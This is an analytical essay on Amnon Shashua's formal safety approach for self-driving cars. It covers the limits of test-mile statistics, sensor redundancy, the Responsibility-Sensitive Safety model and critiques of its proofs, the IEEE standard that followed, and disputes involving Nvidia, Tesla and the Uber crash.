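# Amnon Shashua on formal safety for self-driving cars and on the risks of advanced AI

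## Who Shashua is, and why he says test miles cannot prove a car safe

Amnon Shashua is an Israeli computer scientist and entrepreneur. He holds a chair at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he works on machine learning and on computer vision, which enables machines to interpret images. According to Mobileye's biography of him, he has over 160 papers and 200 patents. He co-founded Mobileye in 1999 on the idea that a single camera with the right software could make driving safer. The company's technology has gone into more than 250 million vehicles, mostly as driver-assistance features, such as automatic braking, that help a human driver who stays in charge. Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 for $15.3 billion, listed it on the stock market again in 2022 and still owns about 77% of it.

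Shashua has started several other companies, including AI21 Labs, which builds language models. In 2024 he founded doubleAI with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer and his co-author on most of his work about driving. doubleAI aims to build AI that reasons as precisely as top specialists. Mobileye (2026) announced on July 23 that he will step down as chief executive once the board appoints a successor, and the board has offered him the chairmanship. Globes' *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* reported that he had not decided whether to take it. In September Mobileye's website still listed him as chief executive.

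His argument about safety starts from a distinction that most engineers in the field accept, between sensing, which works out what is around the car, and planning, also called driving policy, which decides what the car does next. Mobileye treats failures in the two differently because people looking at a road will agree on whether there is a car ahead but may well disagree on whether to yield to it. Engineers can therefore count sensing errors on recorded footage. Recordings are of little use for planning, because other drivers react to what the car does, and a recording only shows how they reacted to what it did at the time.

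### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it naive to try to show that a self-driving car is safe by driving it a long way and counting the crashes. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. They reason that society will not accept from machines the deaths it tolerates from people, so they ask for a rate a thousand times lower, one in a billion per hour. They took this figure from air bags and aviation, and they say it is also the chance that a wing falls off an aircraft in mid-air. Evidence for such a low rate would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Any change to the planning software would mean repeating the whole test, because the change could have introduced a failure that did not exist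 during the earlier driving.

Their Lemma 1 gives a lower bound on the chance that an unsafe car completes a road test without an accident. Suppose a car has an accident with probability p in any given hour, where p is below 0.1, and testers drive it for 1/p independent hours. The chance that they see no accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). Since 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) in this range, that chance is at least e^(−2), or about 13.5%. For small p the true value is higher, close to e^(−1), or about 37%. A car with an unacceptable accident rate will therefore complete such a test without an accident more than one time in three, and the testers will have no way to tell it from a car that never has accidents.

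Shashua and his co-authors argue that driving the billions of miles in a simulator cannot prove a very low accident rate, because a simulator that is accurate for one planning program may be wrong about another. In their thought experiment, engineers have checked a simulator against real roads using one program, and the two accident rates agree to within one in a billion. They then write a new program which, with probability one in a hundred million, makes an odd move that confuses nearby drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator does not model that confusion, so the crash never happens in simulation, and the earlier check did not rule this out. Each new program would therefore need a fresh check of the simulator on real roads, which would take as much driving as testing the program there. Simulation is still good for finding faults and for training, and Mobileye's *Driving Policy* describes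 training the company's planning software that way.

The severity of the mileage problem depends on the safety target. Lemma 1 gives only a number of hours that would be insufficient. To claim with 95% confidence that a rate is below p, testers need about 3/p hours without an event, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses the same factor and gives a factor of about 9 for 99.99% confidence. The thousandfold target therefore requires three billion hours, or ninety billion miles, so the 2017 figure was if anything too low. Parity with human drivers requires three million hours, or ninety million miles, which a thousand cars running ten hours a day would cover in ten months. A car exactly as safe as a human would pass such a test only 5% of the time, but one ten times safer would pass about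 74% of the time.

The human baseline is rough. One death per million hours at 30 miles an hour is one per 30 million miles, while the American rate is a little over one per 100 million miles. At the official rate, showing parity with human drivers would take about 240 million death-free miles. A commercial fleet could still drive that far, so the claim that testing is "infeasible" depends almost entirely on the factor of a thousand.

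Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles with no human driver through September 2025, with roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Such a comparison is possible because injuries are common enough to measure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) puts the human rate at one injury crash in about 50,000 hours, which would come to some 85 crashes over Waymo's distance. There are still too few deaths to compare on their own.

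Shashua's 2017 paper offers two replies to evidence of this kind. The first is that the rate of frequent, milder events need not track the rate of rare, severe ones. The paper makes this point about disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over from the software. The second is that Waymo's total pools many versions of its software. Both replies have some force, but the second goes too far if taken strictly, because it would rule out learning anything from last year's cars. Waymo's record does establish a large improvement on human driving, about tenfold for serious crashes, though nowhere near a thousandfold.

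Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz wrote in an op-ed that self-driving cars should meet a standard "inordinately better than what we humans exhibit today." Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* adds a commercial reason. Cars ten times better than humans would be a triumph for society, but the operator of a large fleet would still face an accident every day. In that article, a thousandfold improvement means 50 million hours between accidents, whereas the figure of a billion hours is for deaths. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which three Mobileye employees co-wrote, sets a target of only one to ten million hours between collisions.

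By 2024 the statistical requirement no longer included the thousandfold target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that the average time between failures be "at least as good as human statistics." Test miles can show that a car meets this requirement. They add a second requirement, that the system eliminate unreasonable risk and that its maker be open about what counts as unreasonable. Human statistics include drunk drivers and people texting, they point out, and the law judges a driver by whether he took care as well as by how often he crashed. A car could beat the human average and still do something reckless every time a certain rare situation came up. This seems to me a stronger objection to counting miles than the one from 2017, because it applies no matter how many miles the car has driven.

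### Sensors that fail separately

Shashua offers a mathematical proof of safety for the car's planning. His model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets safe distances and required responses such that a car obeying them never causes an accident. Sensing can't be proven safe this way, because a camera can always miss something. For sensing, he proposes combining independent systems, whose failure probabilities multiply, so that each needs a manageable amount of testing.

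If two sensing subsystems each miss something critical about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 30,000 squared, or about one in a billion. Engineers can check each subsystem against tens of thousands of hours of recordings instead of driving a billion hours. But if 1% of the failures are shared, say because the same unusual weather makes both fail, the joint rate becomes 1% of one in 30,000, or one in three million hours. That is 300 times worse than if the failures were independent.

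Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume perfect independence. Their condition is

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c measures how far the failures go together. At c = 1 they are no more likely to coincide than chance would have it; the 1% overlap above corresponds to c = 300. The 2017 design has three subsystems and takes a majority vote. It counts two kinds of error, the miss (a real danger that the system overlooks) and the ghost (a danger that is not there, which can cause hard braking in front of another car). If each subsystem commits each error with probability at most p, the chance that the vote goes wrong is at most 6cp². With c = 1 and a target of one in a billion, p can be as high as one in 77,000, which is where the authors get their figure of about 100,000 hours of data.

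Mobileye later settled on two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It calls this arrangement True Redundancy, and Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes "two completely separate self-driving systems." But with only two channels, there is no majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, the miss rates still multiply but the false alarm rates add up, so the car needs another rule to handle false alarms.

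The weak point is c, because showing that it is close to 1 takes more than a billion hours, by the same reasoning as Lemma 1. Nine million hours without a joint failure would only rule out a 1% overlap. Mobileye's recordings from billions of miles of driver assistance don't help much, because few of those cars carry lidar. The case for independence therefore has to rest on how the sensors work. Mobileye argues that radar handles bad weather but has trouble with stray metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog and heavy rain impair both cameras and lidar, but cameras then tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. This is physically plausible, but Mobileye gives no measurement of the overlap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which discusses BMW's Personal Pilot L3, is more cautious and requires each redundant channel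 to keep its original level of integrity, whereas Mobileye sees the much lower target for each channel as a benefit of redundancy.

### Compound systems against end-to-end learning

Multiplying failure rates only works on a system that has parts. This is one reason Shashua has long preferred compound AI systems, which combine several learned and hand-designed parts with defined interfaces, to end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a slide deck for investors by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, classifies Waymo and Mobileye as compound systems and Tesla as end-to-end.

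Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compares how much data the two approaches need. Checking that a system fails with probability below ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and training it probably takes far more. A modular system can need less data if its makers know something about its structure. For instance, suppose it hits another vehicle only when that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the system fails to detect it. Suppose also that detection is no worse for dangerous vehicles than for vehicles in general, which is reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. Then the chance of an accident is at most the product of the two probabilities, and engineers can estimate each from a modest sample. With three such conditions, each with a probability of one in a million multiplied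 by a safety factor of 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10^(−18), far below anything a test could observe directly.

However, the formula also has a remainder term, the chance that the whole system fails even though every module has done its job. The paper gives a bursting tire as an example and assumes that the term is close to zero, but doesn't show that it is. Checking this by testing would again take about 1/ε examples.

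Their second paper of that year, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, written with Shammah, is about planning. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. If accidents happen with probability p, the penalty for one must be around 1/p to affect the average reward much, and the variance of the reward then also grows to about 1/p. When accidents are very rare, this noise overwhelms the learning signal. They proposed letting the program learn to choose its goals, such as which car to let in, and ensuring safety with hard constraints outside the learned part.

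Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also discuss noise in two essays published in May 2026. One of them, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), considers a network trained mostly on routine driving, where several actions are acceptable but the data shows only one. Each routine example shifts the network in a slightly random direction. Over T training steps, an event of probability p contributes a signal of about pT, while the noise grows like the square root of T/d, where d is the dimension of the input. The signal exceeds the noise only when T is greater than roughly 1/(dp²), so an event ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training. When the rare events themselves follow a heavy-tailed distribution, error falls very slowly as data grows. In one example it falls as T^(−0.1), so reducing error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data.

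That last number is somewhat doubtful because it depends on an exponent that the essay ties to the "Chinchilla law" for language models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper reported an exponent of about 0.28 for data, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. With 0.28, the same reduction takes about ten million times more data, which is still a great deal but thirteen orders of magnitude less than the essay's figure. The derivation covers a network with one hidden layer trained by plain gradient descent, and the essay gives no measurement of how heavy the tail of real driving is. The essay's argument is against simply collecting more data, and according to the essay, the analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work."

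The companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), sets out what they would do instead. It gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies facing oncoming traffic. A system could fail on this scene every time, and its average failure rate would barely change. Mobileye's AI agent, Meteor, looks through a model's failures and proposes a description of what they have in common, for example that the model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of footage for similar scenes, or generates them, and tests whether the failure recurs. If it does, the scenes go into training. The method is sensible, but it can only fix failures that the agent can describe, and the essay reports no figures on how much safer it makes a car. It is also not specific to compound systems, so a company with an end-to-end network could use it too.

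People who build end-to-end systems object to the interfaces between modules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in October 2025 that nobody can cleanly separate sensing from planning. Whether to steer around a deep puddle by briefly entering the oncoming lane depends on many small judgments that are hard to write down as rules, and a list of detected objects omits much of what a driver would use to make them. He added that engineers can still have the network produce maps of its surroundings for inspection. His objection concerns the remainder in the 2016 formula, which Shashua assumed to be negligible. If every module meets its specification and the car still does the wrong thing because the interface dropped a detail, the failure belongs to that remainder.

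The theoretical case for modular training is weaker than it once seemed, at least in a neighboring field. The 2016 paper found cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than modular training. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies programs that generate text step by step. It finds that the data needed to train them on final answers alone grows at most linearly with the number of steps. If every step is supervised, the amount doesn't depend on the number of steps, so intermediate supervision still helps, but much less than in the 2016 cases.

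Some designs combine both approaches. *SafetyNet* (2021) lets a learned planner drive and adds a simple fallback layer that checks each planned path and replaces it if it looks unsafe. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

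## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety works, and where its proof stops

A car in the middle of a busy highway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot ensure that none of them hits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to rule out what they call absolute safety, which requires that no accident can follow a car's action. Under RSS's weaker guarantee, a car that obeys the rules will never cause an accident, though it may still be in one.

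The idea behind RSS comes from tort law, where a "duty of care" obliges people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others. Courts decide what was reasonable after the fact, whereas RSS defines it in numbers that a car can check before it acts. Shashua and his co-authors want these numbers to match how people interpret the law, to allow driving agile enough not to block traffic, and to let engineers verify that a car complies. Verification is hard because a harmless-looking move could lead to a crash ten minutes later, and no computer can search every possible future.

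Mobileye summarizes the model in five rules: don't hit the car in front; don't cut in recklessly; treat right of way as given by other drivers, not taken; be careful where you can't see well; and if you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, interprets the rules as a duty to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

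The fifth rule of RSS is the one that comes closest to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. A car may break traffic rules to avoid a crash, for example by veering into the next lane, but only if this causes no other collision. The software therefore never compares victims, and the car will not swerve into one person to save five.

The rules rest on a chain of definitions. The distance between two cars is safe if they could still avoid a collision after one of them did the worst thing the model allows. The model measures distance both along the lane and across it, and the situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. A car alongside in the next lane, for example, is very close lengthwise but harmless while it stays there. The blame time is the last safe moment before the danger began. (The final version of the paper,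 from October 2018, mostly uses "danger threshold" instead, for the first dangerous moment.) Once the situation is dangerous, each car must make a proper response, which limits how it may brake, accelerate or steer. If the cars collide, whichever broke its limits is responsible.

### The following distance

For one car behind another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

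or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the hardest it might accelerate in the meantime. After that it must brake at b_min or harder, while b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the front car, which counts in the rear car's favor.

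Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 m. That is a gap of 1.8 seconds, close to the two-second rule that driving instructors teach. If the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the required gap drops to about 21 m, or 0.7 seconds.

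The theorem holds for either value of b_max, but the choice affects how many crashes happen and whose fault they are. If a car follows at 21 m and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², a follower braking at 5 m/s² will hit it while going about 12 m/s faster. Under the parameters that allowed the short gap, the front car would be responsible because it braked harder than b_max. Shashua and his co-authors leave such values to discussion with regulators, and Mobileye describes them as adjustable by country and situation.

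When two cars approach each other head-on in one lane, both must be able to stop in the space between them. The car driving in the wrong direction has to brake harder.

### Cutting in, crossing and hidden children

No car holds a perfectly straight line, so the sideways rule includes a small margin for wobble. The sideways distance is safe if both cars could accelerate toward each other as hard as the model allows for the response time, then stop moving sideways, and still have that margin between them. The proper response depends on which distance, sideways or lengthwise, was safe just before the danger began. If a car alongside drifts over, the sideways distance was the safe one, so both cars must stop moving sideways. If a car closes in from behind in the same lane, it must brake, and the car in front can drive normally.

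At a junction, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. If it enters anyway, the car with priority must brake if it still has room. A green light gives a car priority, but not the right to hit a car stuck in the intersection. A car must also stop for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light, unless the pedestrian does so too late for the car to stop, in which case the car isn't responsible.

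Limited visibility is harder to deal with, because a car that assumed the worst about every spot it can't see could never leave a parking lot. A hidden car might always be coming fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore lets a car assume that others aren't driving unreasonably. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, for example, it might assume that nobody is doing more than 60. It can then creep forward until it sees enough to go, as a human driver would.

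The difficult case is a child who might run out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The car's camera may not pick up the child until the car is within 0.3 m of the child's path. Under the strict rule the car must be able to stop short of that path, and even at 1 m/s it needs more than 0.4 m to stop. It would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even when passing 5 m to the side of the parked cars. (The paper says that such a child needs about 15 m to stop, which is more than the width of most residential streets. Its own parameters give about 5 m, so at that distance the strict rule only just applies.)

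An earlier version of the paper relaxed the rule. A car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it doesn't speed up after seeing them, brakes at b_min or harder once the response time is over, and moves more slowly on average than the pedestrian between sighting and impact. The highest steady speed that guarantees this, at a distance x to the side, is

v = b_min × (−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x / b_min)).

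With x at 5 m and the same braking and response time as before, v is 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. At that speed the car stops within 1.5 seconds, before the child can reach the car's path, which takes 1.8 seconds. With x at 2 m, the formula allows about 2.6 m/s, and the same child could collide with the car while it is still moving at 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace.

The rule would make the child responsible for that collision. Shashua and his co-authors appeal to common sense and point out that the damage should not be severe when both parties are moving very slowly. The moral choice is to accept some slow collisions with children so that cars can use residential streets at a practical speed. Human drivers routinely accept much worse. But "responsible" can only mean here that the car is not at fault, since a small child chasing a ball is not at fault either.

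The final version drops this formula and lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into its path. The speed the car assumes for a hidden road user becomes a parameter that depends on the place and on who has priority. Whoever sets that parameter still has to make the trade-off.

### The proof

The proof avoids having to consider endless possible futures by looking at one moment at a time. Theorem 1 in the earlier version states that a car is never responsible for an accident if it reacts within the response time, stays within the limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and makes the proper response whenever its situation is dangerous. The proof is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. The car starts out safe or at a standstill. If the next moment isn't dangerous, there is nothing to prove. If it is,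 there was a last safe moment, and the car has responded properly ever since, so any collision is someone else's responsibility. The car can run this check for each neighbor separately and then obey all the resulting limits together.

Part of the theorem is true by definition. Being responsible for a collision means having failed to respond properly, so a car that always responds properly can't be responsible. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) call this part obvious in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*. The theorem is useful only if a proper response is always possible and if no collisions happen when everyone responds properly.

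By Theorem 1, a car in danger from several others at once can meet every constraint by braking both along and across its lane. This works because the model defines the response relative to the road, not to the other car. A car between two trucks drifting inward can stop moving sideways whatever the trucks do, but it would have no good option if it had to steer away from them. The response requires tires that can deliver both kinds of braking together, which may not be possible on ice.

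The final version also proves that there would be no collisions if everyone complied, which it calls "utopia." The proof has to cover cars that can't see each other. If two such cars were in danger, a third car between them would be blocking the view and already responding properly to both. The proof works up from the shortest distances to the longest to show that every car behaves as if it could see all the others.

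In the final version, Shashua and his co-authors acknowledge that when some drivers don't comply with the rules, as happens in real traffic, an accident may have no clearly responsible party, whereas the earlier version held that every accident had at least one. For example, the car you are following might swerve at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle, which you then hit. You did nothing wrong, because you were entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car ahead broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Shashua and his co-authors could have avoided this problem by making cars always leave room for a hidden stopped vehicle, but at 30 m/s that means about 45 m even with very strong brakes, and highway drivers often keep much less.

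The proof assumes that the car knows the position and speed of everything in view. It doesn't cover broken hardware or software bugs, which Shashua and his coauthors leave to existing engineering standards. They rely on redundancy to handle sensing errors.

### Checking the mathematics

Roohi and colleagues tried to write the model down precisely enough for a computer to check. They noted that the original proofs were done by hand, some only as sketches, and they found several problems. In the version they examined, a following car that had braked to a full stop could never move forward again. This was easy to fix, and in Mobileye's current description the car brakes only until it has regained a safe distance or stopped.

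Their objection about delay is more serious. The response time in the formula covers how long a car takes to react, but the model assumes that the car observes others instantly. If its information is out of date, the distance it calculates may be too short, and cars can crash while following the rules. Roohi and colleagues did not see how to repair this. One natural repair is to count the sensing delay as part of the response time, but this requires longer gaps. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 second in the highway example increases the distance from 55 to 77 m.

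In 2018 Roohi and colleagues knew of no automatic tool that could express the problem. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, then proved the rules for movement along the lane in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. Their proof for two cars traveling in the same direction relies on the fact that, at every point in the drive, if both cars braked, the rear one would stop behind the front one. They also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that detect when a car's behavior departs from the model. This removes most of the doubt about the following distance, but the proof does not cover sideways movement.

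It also depends on an assumption, present in the original proof too, that b_min is smaller than b_max, meaning that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) worked out what happens when the rear car brakes harder. The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. A follower with better brakes can have a calculated stopping point behind the leader's and still hit the leader before reaching it. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, but now the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 5 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, so the cars could drive bumper to bumper. The follower needs about 2.9 m, because it is still closing in for more than a second after it starts to brake.

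When the follower has the better brakes and is also the faster car at the end of the response time, Koopman and colleagues take the larger of the original distance and a second one, which simplifies to

(v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a + b_max) ρ² + w² / (2 (b_min − b_max)),

where w is the difference in speed at the end of the response time. Weast worked at Intel, then Mobileye's owner, and Intel funded the research, so this was a correction from RSS's own side. It makes no difference as long as b_min is the weakest braking that the model asks of any car and b_max the strongest it expects from one. It starts to matter when a car adjusts the numbers to the vehicle ahead, say a loaded truck with poor brakes.

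### Ice, hills and unknown brakes

A larger problem, which Koopman and colleagues raise, is that nobody knows the true braking figures at a given moment. The driver in front may have fitted better tires or brakes. The follower's own brakes may be hot, worn or wet. Braking is weaker downhill and on curves, where the tires use some of their grip to turn. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

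A car that always assumed the worst conditions would keep a gap no one would accept on a dry summer day. In their example, both cars are traveling at 25 m/s. In fairly good conditions, with the leader braking at 0.6 to 0.7 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the follower at 0.6 to 1 g, the safe distance is 27 m. With the follower on ice and the same leader on a good surface, it is more than 680 m.

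One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small operating domains, each with its own limits on factors such as braking and slope. Engineers would prove RSS safe within each domain, and the car would switch between domains as conditions changed. It could switch based on what it expected as well as what it measured. In near-freezing weather, it would switch to a domain for icy bridges before detecting any ice, and if a ball rolled into the street, it would slow down in case a child followed.

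Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like "shuffling uncertainty around," and to some extent it is. The car is provably safe only if it has picked the right domain, and how often it picks the wrong one is a statistical question, the kind Shashua wanted to keep out of planning. This question is easier, though, because engineers can compare a car's estimate of the road surface with the real surface without having to account for other drivers' reactions.

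### What counts as a theorem

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the logician Ichiro Hasuo (2022) separates the parts of RSS that mathematics can settle from the parts it can't. He treats each rule as a condition that a car can check immediately, paired with a response that keeps the car safe if it starts while the condition holds. Given assumptions about what other drivers will do, mathematics can prove that the response avoids a collision. It can't strictly prove that the car has acted responsibly, because the five common-sense rules are informal. Shashua and his co-authors define responsibility formally, but they can't prove that their definition matches what a court or the public means by the word. This matters because their promise to regulators is about responsibility.

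Hasuo is also concerned about coverage. He treats each rule as specific to a scenario, such as following, cutting in or crossing, so proving a car safe everywhere would require rules for every scenario it could meet. He expects that to take an enormous effort. The original paper gives more general definitions, which cover intersecting routes and even parking lots, but its proof of Theorem 1 leaves out open areas and hidden road users. The authors call the extension "tedious but straightforward."

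Hasuo's practical answer is to use RSS as a supervisor. A complex planner, which may include machine learning, drives the car as long as some RSS condition holds. When the conditions are about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. Nobody has to prove anything about the complex planner, which operates on a best-effort basis in situations that no rule covers. An incomplete set of rules is therefore still useful, and each rule has to be proved only once.

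The proper response usually ends with the car stopped, which may be unsafe in a live traffic lane. Hasuo and colleagues later developed "goal-aware" RSS, in which the response must also reach a goal, such as stopping on the shoulder. The proof then has to cover a whole sequence of lane changes and braking.

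## How RSS fared in standards, disputes, tests and deployment

Shashua needed more than mathematics to get courts and regulators to accept RSS's definition of responsibility, so he sought agreement on it. On October 17, 2017, he presented the model at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul and asked carmakers and policymakers to write standards that "definitively assign accident fault" when human drivers and self-driving cars collide. According to Intel, he argued that existing rules all assume a driver in control of the car and that self-driving cars need new rules.

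By May 2018 Shashua was working with transport regulators to make RSS an industry standard. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* reported how he expected RSS to work after a crash. Passengers can't be liable for what a driverless car does, so its manufacturer and suppliers must be. They would show that the car's sensing had made no mistake, and since its planning obeys RSS, the other driver would be to blame.

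Some people saw RSS as an attempt to avoid liability. Shashua replied that the model was meant to settle what "safety" means for a self-driving car. The suspicion was reasonable, since a company that defines fault has a stake in the definition. But the car can also be at fault under the rules, for example if its log shows that it followed too closely, and the maker is still responsible for sensing, which is Mobileye's main product.

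He also said that without such a model, self-driving cars would "remain a science project" and never reach mass production. Eight years later, in Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots*, he put Waymo's fleet at 3,500 vehicles. Waymo built a working business without an agreed formula for fault, though a fleet of that size is not mass production.

### What the IEEE standard took from RSS

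The Chinese technology company Baidu announced in July 2018 that it would build RSS into Apollo, its open-source driving platform. The French parts supplier Valeo, already a Mobileye partner, agreed in January 2019 to work on RSS standards, and a Chinese industry alliance for intelligent transport approved a proposal to base a standard on RSS. Intel released an open-source version that researchers could run in the driving simulator CARLA.

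The most important result came from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that writes technical standards. Its working group on safety models began in 2019 under Jack Weast of Intel, who had co-written the correction to the following-distance formula with Koopman. The group's standard, IEEE 2846-2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must consider in common driving situations, but it does not adopt RSS. The assumptions include how fast other road users might be going, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to respond.

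These quantities are parameters in RSS, and the standard leaves their values open. A car using the strict parameters of the earlier highway example (a 55 m gap) and one using the loose ones (21 m) could both conform. The standard also does not assign fault, although Shashua had asked for that in Seoul. He got agreement that a safety model has to state its assumptions, which helps a regulator compare two systems but is much less than he wanted.

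UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, instead specifies following distances directly. At 60 km/h the minimum is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, compared with about 22 m under RSS with the stricter highway parameters. The regulation's 2022 amendments use two models of a careful driver, neither of them RSS, to judge which cut-in collisions a system should be able to avoid. One of them, from Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares stopping distances much as RSS does, but it grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1, so the car begins to brake gently before the gap becomes critical.

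### The dispute with Nvidia

In March 2019 the chip company Nvidia introduced Safety Force Field, a safety model it presented as the first of its kind. Shashua answered within days in a post on Intel's website. He called the model a close replica of RSS, "dressed in green and black" (Nvidia's colors), and argued that Nvidia had mostly changed the vocabulary. Nvidia denied copying and said that its model follows from one core principle, whereas RSS needs separate rules for separate cases.

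In Nvidia's model, every road user has a "safety procedure", such as braking in its lane at a set rate. A vehicle's "claimed set" consists of the places it would occupy during that procedure and the times it would occupy them. If two vehicles' claimed sets overlap, the situation is unsafe, and each vehicle must then do at least as well as it would by following its safety procedure. RSS treats distances along and across the lane separately. It also provides a way to determine who is to blame afterwards, which Nvidia's model is not designed to do.

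The two models have a lot in common. Both check whether everyone could still avoid a crash by braking now, both constrain a planner that they don't control in detail, and both come with a proof that nobody collides if everybody complies. Shashua had published all of that first. The rule for following distance is older than either model, though. In 1981 the traffic researcher Peter Gipps described drivers who choose a speed that lets them stop safely if the car ahead brakes, given a reaction time and an estimate of the other car's braking. RSS's treatment of sideways movement, right of way and blame was new, and the two models differ most on sideways movement.

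### Tesla, Uber and a red light in Jerusalem

Shashua had already fallen out with Tesla in 2016. Mobileye supplied the camera chip for the first version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. That May, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, and in July Mobileye said it would not supply later versions. In September Shashua told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" with a system not designed to handle every situation. Mobileye added that it had warned Elon Musk in 2015 against letting drivers take their hands off the wheel.

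Tesla said that Mobileye had found out about its in-house vision system, tried to make it stop that work and pay more, and brought up safety only after Tesla refused. Both accounts may be true, since a supplier can have both a commercial grievance and a valid safety concern. The US National Transportation Safety Board largely agreed with Shashua's safety concern. It found in 2017 that Autopilot's design had let the driver go too long without paying attention, and that this contributed to the crash.

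His disagreement with Tesla later moved to sensors. In a 2024 interview with the Associated Press, which Carrier Management republished, he praised Tesla's technical abilities but doubted that a system with only cameras could ever let the driver look away. He thought better algorithms and more computing power would not be enough without additional kinds of sensor. Tesla has since gone ahead with cameras alone. *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi service to Orlando* (Bockover, 2026) reported the service's July launch in the city that Mobileye and Volkswagen had picked for their own first service. The launch shows that a company can put such cars on the road, but it does not establish how safe they are, and by Shashua's reasoning about test miles, a few months of rides could not do so either.

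On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Eight days later, Shashua published an editorial arguing that experience with driver assistance matters in safety-critical work. Mobileye had run its standard software on the view from a camera pointed at a screen playing the video released by police. Despite the poor image quality, the software detected Herzberg and the bicycle about one second before impact.

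This was a fair demonstration that ordinary driver-assistance software could detect her in dark footage, but it could not show that such software would have saved her. A car travelling at about 18 m/s that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² still hits a person 18 m ahead at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. The real scene was probably easier to see than the video, so the software might well have detected her earlier. A single clip, chosen because it was known to show a pedestrian, also can't show how often the software detects pedestrians who aren't there.

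The test also addressed the wrong failure. The Safety Board found that Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, discarding the record of her movement each time, so it never determined that she was walking into the car's path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

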